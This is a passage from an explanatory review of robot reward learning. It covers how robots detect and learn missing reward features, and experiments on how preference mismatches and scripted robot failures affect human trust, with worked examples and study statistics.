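Demonstrations give the robot more time to compute, so it can consider weights and confidence together. In the 2020 experiments, it compared 19 sets of weights, each combined with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and began by treating all 171 combinations as equally likely. Each demonstration then raised the probability of the combinations that predicted it well. If one set of weights explains what people do, the probability concentrates on that set at a high β. If none does, the probability spreads across all the sets at the lowest values of β.

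This worked in the simplest cases. When the 12 participants kept the coffee away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of their demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

The researchers then repeated the second task with the person starting in a different position. Some of the demonstrations that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The coffee robot makes the reverse error because it has a feature for closeness to its owner but none for the laptop.

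The opposite error also occurred when a single demonstration looked noisy to a robot that had the right feature. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and most lowered it gradually. But under the robot's definition of the feature, the best path drops straight to the table and stays just above it. The robot identified the correct weights only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

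The coffee example shows how moving the laptop can expose a missing feature. Suppose the owner chooses the detour once in each scene. A robot with closeness penalty w gives those choices the probabilities

σ(β(w − 1)) in scene 1 and σ(β(−1 − w)) in scene 2,

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. In scene 1 alone, a large w makes the detour almost certain, so the robot can be confident and wrong. With both scenes, the two numbers inside σ always add up to −2β, so any w that makes one detour more likely makes the other less likely. The best compromise is w = 0, which gives each detour a probability of σ(−β). For β of zero or more this is never above one half, so the product of the two probabilities never exceeds 1/4. It reaches 1/4 at β = 0, where the robot models its owner as tossing a coin.

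With a laptop feature that has a penalty of 2, and no closeness penalty, the robot gives each detour a probability of σ(β). The two choices together then become more probable as β rises:

| β | Best fit without a laptop feature | Fit with a laptop penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.91 |

The warning is much weaker if the laptop rarely moves. Suppose the owner makes ten choices, nine in scene 1 and one in scene 2, and takes the detour every time. The robot can give each of the nine detours a probability of almost 90% and the tenth almost 10% by combining a small β with a very large w. The ten choices together then have a probability of about 0.039, compared with 0.001 if each were a coin toss. The robot would conclude that its owner dislikes having it close and made one mistake. Bobu and colleagues say that mistaking a mismatch for noise in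 this way is perhaps the biggest limitation of their work.

### Teaching the missing feature

A low β indicates that the robot lacks a feature but doesn't identify which one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues have the robot request feature traces when β falls below a threshold. These are the short movements from above the laptop to a comfortable distance. The robot learns a feature from them and adds it to its reward function with a weight of zero. It then uses the push it couldn't explain to update that weight and plans a new path.

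Feature traces are efficient because a neural network can learn from comparisons between their positions. Each position on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. All traces should also start at about the same value and end at about the same value. Ten traces of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, yield 7,500 such comparisons. The traces include positions right above the laptop, which a good demonstration of the task would avoid.

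An expert who knew the algorithm tested the feature-trace method on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature. The researchers compared it with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The feature-trace method learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more positions on average (61, compared with 39 in the traces). When the robot planned 100 paths with each learned reward, the paths from the feature-trace method also scored better.

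The expert's method still depended on the researchers choosing the network's inputs. They had trouble training it on positions and orientations together because it picked up spurious correlations, so they gave it one or the other. If the missing feature were unknown, someone would first have to guess whether it concerned where the cup was or how the robot held it.

### Tests with non-experts

To see whether other people could teach features, the researchers recruited 12 users aged 18 to 30. All had a technical background, and 11 were men. The pandemic prevented a study with the real arm, so participants dragged a simulated one with a cursor. They practised on one feature and saw how well they had taught it. They then gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person. The last required more room in front of the person than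 at the side.

The features they taught had much smaller errors than untrained ones (p < 0.0001). The taught features weren't significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964), but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean the two are equally good.

After seeing pictures of the learned features, participants tended to agree that the robot had learned the right ones. That belief is closer to trust than anything in the 2018 survey about unintended learning, but participants formed it before any robot had carried a cup using those features. The better teachers were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the pictures (p = 0.001). Participants' confidence was therefore somewhat related to what the robot had learned, as calibrated trust would require.

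No participant went through the whole process. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so nobody had to see a failure and work out what was missing, and an expert supplied the pushes that set the new features' weights. Even with this help, the non-experts' features were at a disadvantage, because an expert gave the other method's demonstrations on the real arm. The rewards based on non-experts' features were still more accurate.

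Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, also tested robots that started without any features and learned them one at a time from people. Their method still beat learning from demonstrations most of the time, but its advantage was less clear, with mixed results when novices had taught the features in simulation. Some features may also be too abstract to teach by moving a robot's arm. For example, a user who wants a robot to make her feel comfortable might not know where to start moving the arm.

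### Missing features and misplaced ones

A robot that asks for traces after every unexplained push may learn the same feature twice. Suppose an arm learned its laptop feature while the laptop was on the left side of the table. When the laptop moves to the right, the feature still refers to the left side, so the robot can't explain the owner's push and asks her to teach it about laptops again. If this happens often, the robot collects many overlapping features, and one of them is more likely to explain a push by coincidence.

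*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a robot to tell a misplaced feature from a missing one. The robot measures how far each object has moved since training. If a person pushes it near a laptop and none of its features explains the push, it shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back by the distance the laptop moved. It then estimates its confidence in each feature again, as if the laptop had never moved. If a feature now explains the push, the robot attaches that feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

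One example is a simulated arm that has learned one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, without knowing which object each belongs to. Near the laptop's new position, both features are zero on both the planned and corrected paths, so neither can explain the user's push. After the shift, the laptop feature falls from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stays at zero. The push can therefore be explained as an attempt to avoid the laptop, so the robot moves the laptop feature.

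This demonstrates that the method can work, but it doesn't give a success rate for a group of users. Like the earlier confidence estimates, the method also assumes that people correct one feature at a time. If the robot doesn't know which object moved, it has to try several possibilities. The method doesn't cover features that a robot learned badly from too little data, which Lourenço and colleagues leave to future work.

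The test might fix the coffee robot's behaviour without finding the real fault. In scene 2, the robot would shift both routes back to where the laptop used to be, beside the owner. The route she rejected would then pass close to her and the one she wanted probably wouldn't, so the closeness feature would seem to explain her push. The robot would attach that feature to the laptop and start avoiding it, as she wants. But it would no longer have a feature for keeping its distance from people, which someone else in the house might want.

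### Features from images and language models

A robot that works from camera images has no list of features that a designer could check for omissions. A vision encoder, a neural network, compresses each image into a short set of numbers, and the robot can respond only to what those numbers preserve. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has learned from many people to pick up a bag of chips. It often squeezes the middle of the bag, but its user wants it to hold the edges so that the chips stay whole.

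The proposed remedy uses a person's judgements to change the encoder. She ranks sets of three videos of the robot according to her preferences. The method treats one video in each set as a reference and adjusts the encoder until the video she considers more similar to the reference also gets numbers closer to the reference's. The robot then earns a higher reward the more closely its behaviour matches a video she likes. She never has to name the feature she cares about, which helps if she can recognize a bad grasp but can't describe what makes it bad.

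In one simulated test, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. After the researchers adjusted its encoder using 150 rankings from a simulated person, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. With the same rankings, a network that learned to score images directly led to a success rate of about 10% at most. Heat maps showed that this network responded to the robot's arm and the background, which were irrelevant to the preference. The adjusted encoder responded to the objects, the places where the robot touched them, and the goal. With only 25 rankings, the adjusted encoder still led to success about 45% of the time.

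Tian and colleagues also tested three tasks on real hardware: picking up the bag of chips, picking up a cup, and putting a fork in a bowl. They report that their method needed a fifth as much human ranking data as the usual approach, which saves time because collecting 200 rankings for a single task took them about a day. They built the reward from 20 human rankings and used it to generate many more artificial ones.

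A robot that makes better use of rankings can still lack a feature the user cares about. In the simulations, the researchers retrained only the encoder's last layer, so retraining couldn't have recovered any detail that earlier layers had discarded. The choice of videos also matters, because if the laptop is beside the owner in every video, nobody can tell from her rankings whether she cares about the laptop or about herself. A low β is also less likely to expose the error, because a flexible network can usually be fitted to a handful of rankings. These tests measured how well robots satisfied a preference, so they again support the link from mismatch to behaviour, but they didn't measure how much anyone trusted the robots.

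Designers could also ask a language model to list what people care about when a robot carries coffee, and the list would probably include a laptop. The robot would still need to measure each suggested feature reliably with its sensors and learn its weight from the owner. In scene 1, the coffee robot would then have features for both the laptop and the owner, and her detours would fit either one equally well. To find out which one explained the detours, the robot would have to ask her or wait until she moved the laptop.

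## Experiments comparing matched and unmatched preferences

None of the experiments with missing features measured users' trust in the robot. Testing whether a poor match lowers trust requires varying the match between robot and user while keeping the task the same. A University of Michigan group did this with a simulated robot that gives advice, in the same town search it used to test the Beta model of trust. The group varied the robot's weights but not its features, so its results are only indirect evidence about missing features.

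### A robot that advises on risk

Each mission has 40 sites. At each one, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and the robot advises the participant whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The participant makes the final decision, then rates her trust in the recommendations on a slider. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy, and a participant who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. In the version that Bhat and colleagues describe in their book chapter, participants have 25 minutes and 23 of the sites contain a threat. Using the vehicle at every site would take about ten minutes, and a participant who never used it would lose 115 points of health.

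The robot's reward function has two features, lost health and lost time. Their weights add up to 1, so the weight on health alone describes the robot's priorities. Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot, and the researchers didn't tell her which version she had:

- The non-learner kept its own weights and assumed that the participant shared them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights from her choices and used them to predict her trust and her decisions. It still recommended whatever suited its own weights.
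- The adaptive learner made the same estimate and adopted the participant's weights as its own.

The non-adaptive learner makes the comparison more informative, because it separates learning what someone wants from acting on it.

### Trust with and without a good starting estimate

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot with 12 engineering students. The robot began with a uniform prior, treating every possible weight on health as equally likely. After each mission, participants answered a nine-question trust questionnaire. They trusted the adaptive learner more than the non-learner (p = 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014), and they agreed with its recommendations more often (p = 0.003 and p = 0.009).

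The slider ratings gave a weaker result. Averaged over the mission, they were higher for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (p = 0.044), but no other difference between versions was significant. The pilot paper also claims in its conclusion that performance improved, but it reports no performance results.

Bhat and Shi then ran two larger experiments with 54 students in total. In the first, 30 people worked with a robot that started from an informed prior, an estimate of typical priorities based on earlier participants' choices. In the second, 24 people worked with a robot that started from a uniform prior, as in the pilot. The averages were:

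| Prior | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | Trust after the last site | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Informed | Agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Informed | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
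| Uniform | Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Uniform | Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uniform | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner scored significantly higher than both other versions on trust, agreement and intended reliance. Participants also found the work less frustrating with it. The two versions with fixed weights received lower trust ratings after the last site than on average, which suggests that trust declined as unwelcome recommendations accumulated.

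The non-adaptive learner earned barely more trust than the non-learner, even though it was estimating what each participant wanted. Participants saw only its recommendations, which still reflected its own priorities. A household robot that learns that its owner wants it to avoid the laptop, but keeps crossing it, might gain just as little trust.

Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment. The researchers calculated it from the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities the participant had stated beforehand. In their book chapter, Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and so made similar decisions whichever robot advised them. If so, the score doesn't measure how good the advice was, because people overrode the advice they disliked.

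The same explanation affects how to interpret the agreement figures. A participant who follows 36 of 40 recommendations may be relying on the robot, or the robot may be recommending what she would have done anyway. The second is more likely with an adaptive learner, because it is designed to match her preferences. The questionnaire on intended reliance avoids this problem, but it measures what participants expect to do, and none of them had to let the robot act alone.

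### Why adapting helped in only one experiment

Bhat and Shi attribute the difference between their experiments to how much the robot could improve. In the first experiment, the informed prior came from the choices of earlier students who were similar to the participants, and most people in this task care more about health than time, so the robot started with roughly the right weights and had little to learn. The prior apparently also set the non-learning robot's fixed weights, as it did in the pilot, so that robot was also well matched to participants in the first experiment and badly matched in the second.

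An invented example shows how large the effect can be. It again uses the simulation's costs of 10 for a delay and 10 for an injury. If w is the weight on health and p is the chance of a threat, the armoured vehicle is worth using when

w × p × 10 > (1 − w) × 10, or p > (1 − w) ÷ w.

A participant with a health weight of 0.75 wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 33%. A robot with a weight of 0.70 recommends it above 43%, so the two disagree only between 33% and 43%. In the simulations most scans gave values near 10% or 90%, so few sites would fall in that range. A robot with a weight of 0.50, the average of a uniform prior, would recommend the vehicle only if the chance were above 100%, which is impossible. It would therefore send the participant in unprotected at every dangerous site. (The calculation ignores any planning the robot does to influence future trust.)

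A mismatch in weights gives people no reason to object if it doesn't change the robot's recommendation. In the group's simulations, people who cared more about time than health trusted a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5 about as much as one that adapted. Their weights differed from the fixed robot's, but both favored going in without the vehicle.

In the first experiment, participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012), although they trusted both about equally. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the robot less predictable. The difference could also be due to chance. They compared the robots on seven measures, and if the robots did not really differ on any of them and the measures were independent, at least one comparison would still come out significant about 30% of the time.

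Starting with good weights may also be better than learning them during the task. In the table, average trust was 0.73 in the well-matched non-learner and 0.65 in the robot that adapted from a uniform prior, perhaps because the adaptive robot made poor recommendations while learning. But different people took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment.

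The book chapter doesn't add any participants. It describes 24 students with the same average age and number of women as Bhat and Shi's second experiment, and its table of results is identical. The pilot may also overlap with that experiment, because the researchers were still collecting data when they wrote it up and both studies used the same prior, but this is unclear from both papers. The evidence comes from 54 to 66 people, depending on the overlap, all students at one university. The researchers also didn't vary the level of danger with real participants, so their claim that matching matters little when danger is low is based only on simulations.

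### From wrong weights to a missing feature

In every version of the town search, the robot and the participant considered the same two things, health and time. The experiments therefore tested weight mismatch, and they support the claim that unwanted behaviour lowers trust. This probably holds for feature mismatch too, since participants see the robot's recommendation but not its reward function. If a missing feature led to equally unwelcome advice equally often, participants would have much the same reasons to lose trust.

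The benefit of adapting is less likely to carry over to preferences that the robot has no feature for. In the town search, some value of w always described the participant's priorities fairly well, so the adaptive learner could find it. Suppose a participant with a health weight of 0.75 also wants to avoid using the noisy vehicle next to occupied homes, and the robot has no feature for homes. At a site with a 90% chance of a threat, she goes in without the vehicle if there is a home next door and uses it otherwise. Under the simulation's costs, going in without the vehicle fits a health weight below 0.53, and using it fits a higher one. If both kinds of site are equally common, the robot's estimate ends up near 0.53.

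A robot with that weight recommends the vehicle only when the chance of a threat is above about 90%. At a site with a 60% chance and no homes nearby, it would advise her to go in without the vehicle, although she would want it. A non-learner with a fixed weight of 0.70 would have recommended the vehicle there. Adapting to her choices has made the robot's advice worse, so the adaptive learner might well lose the trust it gained in the experiments.

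The pattern of errors also differs. A robot that undervalues health always recommends too much risk, and a participant can learn to allow for that. A robot that doesn't account for homes gives good advice at some sites and bad advice at others, and she may not work out why. These experiments didn't test that situation, which could lower her trust further or persuade her that the robot is mostly right and occasionally unlucky.

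Participants could also reject bad advice before it did any harm, and a mistake lost them only points in a game. To prevent a mistake, the owner of a robot arm has to stop it while it is moving a cup. If anything, a mismatch should therefore damage trust more, but an owner who can physically correct the arm may feel more in control than someone who can only reject suggestions.

### Noticing a mismatch

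A mismatch can affect trust only if the person notices it. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested whether people could notice mismatches when robot arms brought an empty spoon to their mouth, fitted a shoe and put a jacket on them. The 30 participants were able-bodied adults aged 20 to 39.

Before each task, participants chose how fast the robot should move and how often it should speak. Depending on the task, they also chose how close it should come with the spoon or stated how far they could move their foot or arm. They could pretend to have an injury. The robot then did the task twice. In two of the three tasks, it followed their choices in one run and deliberately different ones in the other. In the remaining task, it ignored their choices in both runs. Participants had to identify the run that followed their preferences or answer that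 they weren't sure.

Participants were right in 72% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. The detailed figures imply that they identified the matching run in 47 of 60 tasks. When neither run matched, they recognized this in 18 of 30 tasks, and in the other 12 they thought the robot had followed preferences it had ignored. Some said afterwards that they had expected one of the runs to match, even though the researchers had warned them that might not happen.

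People usually notice when a robot does what they asked, but they may also see a match where there is none. These participants knew what to look for and could compare two runs. Someone at home, who sees only one run and has other things to think about, would probably miss more.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that the interaction "was more pleasant when it was using the preferences". The average was 4.02 out of 5 for tasks with one matching run and 3.27 for tasks with none. This supports the idea that people like having their preferences followed, but only indirectly, because participants never rated the matching and non-matching runs separately and the question assumed that the robot had used their preferences at some point.

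Canal and colleagues measured trust only once, after all three tasks, so we can't tell from the average of 3.42 out of 5 whether following preferences raised it. The study therefore supports only the claims that a mismatch changes the robot's behaviour and that users notice the change. It also didn't involve a missing feature, because participants chose from a list of options the robot already understood.

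### Adaptiveness, failure and control

People's impression that a robot adapts to them may matter as much as whether it does. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust*, Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues (2021) asked 15 people to carry a table between two areas of a laboratory, 12 times with another person and then 12 times with a two-armed mobile robot. The robot stopped if the participant steered it too close to an obstacle. Seven participants had this failure or let go before the robot was ready, and the other eight had no failures.

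Afterwards, participants who had experienced a failure gave lower ratings for trust (3.07, compared with 4.16) and for perceived adaptiveness, the robot's ability to adjust to the user's needs (3.24, compared with 4.04). Both differences were significant at p = 0.04. Across all 15 participants, those who found the robot more adaptive also tended to trust it more (correlation of 0.74).

In this experiment, the robot stopped to avoid a collision that the participant's own steering had made likely. Participants who experienced a failure rated the robot as less adaptive, even though it hadn't misread a preference. One participant complained that the display turned red without showing him what he had done wrong. People may treat any unexplained failure as a sign that a robot isn't responding to them, so a low adaptiveness rating doesn't show that a preference mismatch is why they trust it less.

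The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups, so participants who were nervous around the robot may have steered it badly and also trusted it less. Anxious participants tended to rate the robot as less adaptive. The questions about adaptiveness and trust also overlap. Bender and colleagues point out that their adaptiveness items resemble another scale's items for technical competence, which most definitions treat as part of trust. The study had 15 participants and made seven group comparisons, so two results at p = 0.04 are suggestive at best.

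Another experiment varied who controlled the personalisation. Forty people exercised for almost an hour with Nao, a small humanoid robot. For half, the robot chose the exercises, asked after each pair which one they had preferred, and used the answers to choose the next pair. The other half chose the type of exercise themselves each time. The group whose robot learned their preferences rated it as more competent (6.55 out of 9, compared with 5.40) and reported a stronger alliance with it (2.80, compared with 1.99). The alliance questionnaire comes from psychotherapy, where it measures a client's trust in a therapist and their sense of working towards a shared goal.

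The group whose robot learned their preferences reported a stronger alliance than the group that chose, even though the robot did what the second group asked every time. The learning robot could only guess, and after seven comparisons it had identified the favourite type of exercise for 65% of its users. Trust therefore seems to depend on more than how well a robot's behaviour matches its user's wishes. A statistical analysis suggested that people felt a stronger alliance because the learning robot seemed more competent. Asking for an opinion after every pair of exercises could also have made it seem more attentive.

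The result may not apply to a robot arm carrying a cup of hot coffee, because an unwanted exercise is a mild disappointment and trust in a coach differs from trust in a machine that could cause damage. A hidden operator also entered participants' spoken answers and moved Nao back into position, so they never encountered the recognition errors that a learning robot would normally make. Everyone used the robot only once, so the experiment can't show whether the alliance would survive repeated wrong guesses.

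### Doing as people do, or as they want

The adaptive learner in the town search gained trust by matching people's choices. This worked because people were choosing for the same situation in which they received advice. A robot that learns from demonstrations often lacks that advantage. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a self-driving car to copy their own driving.

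Fifteen students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they sat as passengers while four versions of an autonomous car drove parts of the same route. One reproduced the participant's own driving, one reproduced another participant's, one drove aggressively, and one drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that participants wouldn't recognize their own recordings. They scored how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car in front, the point where braking began, and the speed in turns.

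Participants generally preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), but mostly didn't realise it. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. The more defensive the style they believed was their own, the more defensive the style they preferred (r = 0.86). The style they believed was their own correlated much less with how they had actually driven (r = 0.40). One participant, watching a recording of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

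A car that learned from these people's driving could therefore have reproduced it perfectly and still missed what they wanted. It would have learned the reward weights they used as drivers and applied them when they were passengers. A car with no feature for whether the person is driving or riding can't learn that the preference changes. Making every car a little more cautious than its owner wouldn't have solved the problem, because the preferred style also varied between tasks, and in one the average participant wanted the car to drive slightly more aggressively than they did.

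The high correlation between preferred and perceived styles has two possible explanations. People may want a car to drive as they think they drive, or they may decide that whichever style they like must be their own. In a survey of 352 people, most respondents wanted a self-driving car to be less aggressive than the habits they reported for themselves. This hints that people's beliefs about their own driving don't fully explain their preferences.

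Basu and colleagues showed how a robot can learn the wrong preference from an accurate demonstration, but they asked about comfort, safety and everyday use, not trust. There is some evidence that a better match would increase trust. Bhat and colleagues cite work by Natarajan and colleagues in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adapting to their changing preferences.

One alternative to copying is to let passengers compare rides, as the students did in the second session, but the car still has to offer a ride they like. The students had only four styles to choose from, so the researchers learned which one each person liked best, but not how that person would ideally want to be driven. A few participants also judged the cars by aspects of driving that the researchers hadn't measured, so a car limited to the study's features could not have learned everything they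 cared about.

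## Experiments in which people teach a robot and it then fails

In the town search, the robot estimated participants' priorities from decisions they were making anyway, so nobody set out to teach it. When someone has deliberately taught a robot and it fails, her own teaching is another possible cause. Researchers who study how teachers react to failure usually decide in advance when the robot will fail, so that everyone in a group sees the same thing. Their experiments support the link from unwanted behaviour to a change in trust, and a few also show how teachers explain the behaviour. None of them covers the first link, because the failures were scripted rather than caused by a missing feature.

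### A small error after steady progress

Human teachers tend to forgive a student who is clearly improving and makes a small mistake. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots’ Errors on Human Teachers’ Trust*, expected people to be as lenient with a robot. To avoid relying on their own judgement of which errors were small or big, they first asked 173 people to rate how severe various robot errors would be in food preparation. Another 138 people then taught robots their preferences for food-preparation tasks online. The robots improved over several rounds of practice. At the end, depending on the group, the robot made no error, a small error or a big one.

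The small error significantly lowered trust, even though the teachers had noticed the robots' progress beforehand, and the big error lowered it further. Aliasghari (2021) reports in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, a thesis on the same experiment (with 139 participants instead of 138), that the teachers' perceptions of the robots improved as the robots did.

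One possible reason is that an error with trivial consequences can still be strong evidence that the robot hasn't learned. In an invented example, an owner has taught her robot arm to carry coffee around her laptop and has watched it improve. She is 90% sure that it has learned the task. An arm that has learned it would fail in one delivery out of 20, and one that hasn't would fail in half. On the next delivery, the cup clips the corner of the laptop, but nothing spills. That failure is ten times as likely from an arm that hasn't learned, so she should now be only 47% sure that hers has. Her estimate of the chance that a delivery will succeed drops from about 91% to 71%.

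The calculation would produce the same figures for a flooded keyboard, because it depends on how often each kind of robot fails and ignores the damage. Yet big errors reduced trust more. Trust also depends on what a person stands to lose, and a big error may remind her of that. A well-trained robot may also be especially unlikely to make a big error, so such an error would be stronger evidence that the training had failed.

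Another possible reason is timing, which the Beta model of trust can't represent. The owner in the earlier example starts with a = 8 and b = 2 and counts each failure as 3 and each success as 1. If her robot fails three times and then succeeds three times, her trust ends at 11 ÷ 22, or 0.50. Her trust also ends at 0.50 if the robot fails twice, succeeds three times and then fails again. Most teachers would see a difference, because the first robot seems to have finished learning and the second seems to have lost what it learned.

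Aliasghari and colleagues placed the error only at the end, so their experiment can't show whether a late error lowers trust more than an early one. The groups also saw different numbers of errors, and in the Beta model an extra error would lower trust whenever it occurred. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to compare robots like the two above, which make the same errors in a different order.

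Participants taught the robots their own preferences, so this experiment is closer to household use than those in which people teach a target that the researchers chose. But the experiment compared errors by severity, and a kitchen robot can make errors that have little to do with preferences, such as dropping food. It therefore doesn't show whether teachers react worse to errors about their preferences than to other errors.

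Trust also correlated with participants' personality traits and with how readily they trusted other people, which fits Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. The same small error could therefore lead one owner to stop using a robot but barely bother another.

People judge whether a robot is learning partly by how it moves. In a separate experiment for the thesis, 167 people watched a student robot practise a physical task. Aliasghari varied where the robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused, and these changes affected how confident, proficient and eager to learn it seemed. A coffee robot that slowed down and looked towards the laptop might convince its owner that it had understood her, even if it had no feature for the laptop. She would then be more surprised when it crossed the laptop.

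People may react differently when the robot is in the room, so Moorman and colleagues planned both in-person and remote sessions. In related experiments on robots that learn while the user is there, physical presence significantly affected how safe the robot seemed and how much people trusted it (p < 0.001 for both). An online experiment is therefore better evidence of whether errors lower trust than of how much trust an owner would lose with a real arm moving next to her.

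### Blaming oneself

In an experiment on learning from demonstration, participants taught a robot three tasks, but a program had already determined whether the robot would succeed or fail. Each participant used one of three methods: moving the robot's arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching), steering it with a controller (teleoperation), or doing the task themselves while sensors recorded their movements (motion capture).

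When the robot failed, people trusted it less (p < 0.001). They also trusted themselves less (p = 0.004) and believed that others would trust them less (p < 0.001). Their impressions of both the robot and themselves got worse, and they found the task harder. The p-values mean that the differences in trust are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how much trust people lost.

The program had fixed the outcome, so the participants could not have caused the failure, and their loss of trust in themselves was unwarranted. Similarly, if a robot lacks a feature, its owner can demonstrate the detour around the laptop perfectly and the robot will still attribute it to something else.

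The researchers used a mediation analysis to examine where the self-doubt came from. This method separates the part of an effect that occurs through an intermediate variable from the rest. As an invented example, suppose that failure lowers teachers' trust in themselves by 1 point on average, but by only 0.3 points when comparing teachers who expect others to think equally well of them. The researchers would then attribute the other 0.7 points to the opinions teachers expect from others. In the experiment, people's trust in themselves depended heavily on what they thought others, including the robot, thought of them (p < 0.001).

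So a teacher may feel that the robot is judging her. But the order of events is less certain than the term "mediation" suggests, because the researchers controlled whether the robot failed and only measured what people thought others believed. Losing confidence in her own teaching might lead someone to expect a poor opinion from others, which could produce the same statistics.

If people do feel judged, the way a robot asks for help could matter. "Please show me again" suggests that the first demonstration was poor. A robot that said it had no way to take laptops into account would correctly attribute the failure to itself, but none of these experiments compared the two messages.

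Kinesthetic teaching also left people with a lower impression of themselves than teleoperation (p = 0.017) or motion capture (p < 0.001) did. This is a little worrying for robots that learn from pushes, because pushing the arm is also a form of kinesthetic teaching. Perhaps people find the arm awkward to move and blame their own lack of skill.

Age may also matter. In a later experiment where older and younger adults taught a robot by demonstration, the older adults were significantly more critical of its performance and found the teaching process less usable. Many proposed household robots are meant for older people, and results from younger participants may overestimate how favourably older users would respond.

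### Does taking part protect trust?

If teaching makes people blame themselves for a robot's failure, it might also make them more patient with the robot. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested this with a virtual robot learning to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They randomly assigned participants to teach the robot interactively or to supervise it. The researchers controlled the robot's improvement over 15 trials, from frequent mistakes to almost flawless performance. Participants reported their trust throughout the training.

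The interactive teachers lost less trust after the early mistakes than the supervisors did. They also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and gave themselves more credit for its improvement. These differences held even when the robot learned slowly. Because the experiment randomly assigned people to teach or supervise, it is fairly good evidence that interactive teaching caused the differences.

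People seem to have overestimated the effect of their teaching in both this experiment and the demonstration experiment. The teachers here took credit for an improvement that would have happened on schedule anyway, while people in the earlier experiment blamed themselves for a failure they hadn't caused and lost trust in themselves.

This might explain their patience. Someone who thinks her teaching is working can treat an early mistake as a normal part of training, while a supervisor sees only a robot getting things wrong. This could also explain why they trusted the robot more on other tasks, since a person who believes she taught it one thing has reason to think she could teach it another.

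Chi and Malle's robot always improved, so patience with it was justified. But a robot that lacks a feature can look the same in the early trials. Suppose that two coffee robots each fail about half of their first five deliveries. One has a laptop feature with too small a weight and is gradually correcting it. The other has no laptop feature, and its successes depend on where the laptop happens to be. A patient owner who expects both to improve is right only about the first, and she would keep trusting the second for longer than a supervisor would. Interactive teaching could therefore raise trust while making it less well calibrated. An experiment in which every robot learns could not detect this effect.

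Other evidence suggests that taking part can reduce trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that asking people for feedback on a machine-learning system lowered their trust in it and their impression of its accuracy. People asked for feedback look for errors and may notice some they would otherwise have missed. This would help reconcile the finding with Chi and Malle's, because they compared teachers with supervisors, who were presumably also watching for errors, and not with people who simply used the robot.

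The experiments on robots that learn in the user's presence did not find that taking part in the learning raised or lowered trust. The researchers varied how much the user took part, which changed how humanlike the robot seemed (p = 0.001). Trust varied instead with how successful people thought the robot was (p < 0.001), but people who already trusted a robot may have judged its success more generously. Taking part could also affect trust indirectly by changing how successful the robot seems.

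Perceived success is probably the most important of these influences for an owner whose robot keeps failing. Interactive teaching might help the owner trust the robot for longer, but if the missing feature causes failures week after week, the owner would eventually see that the robot wasn't succeeding.

### How errors change the teaching

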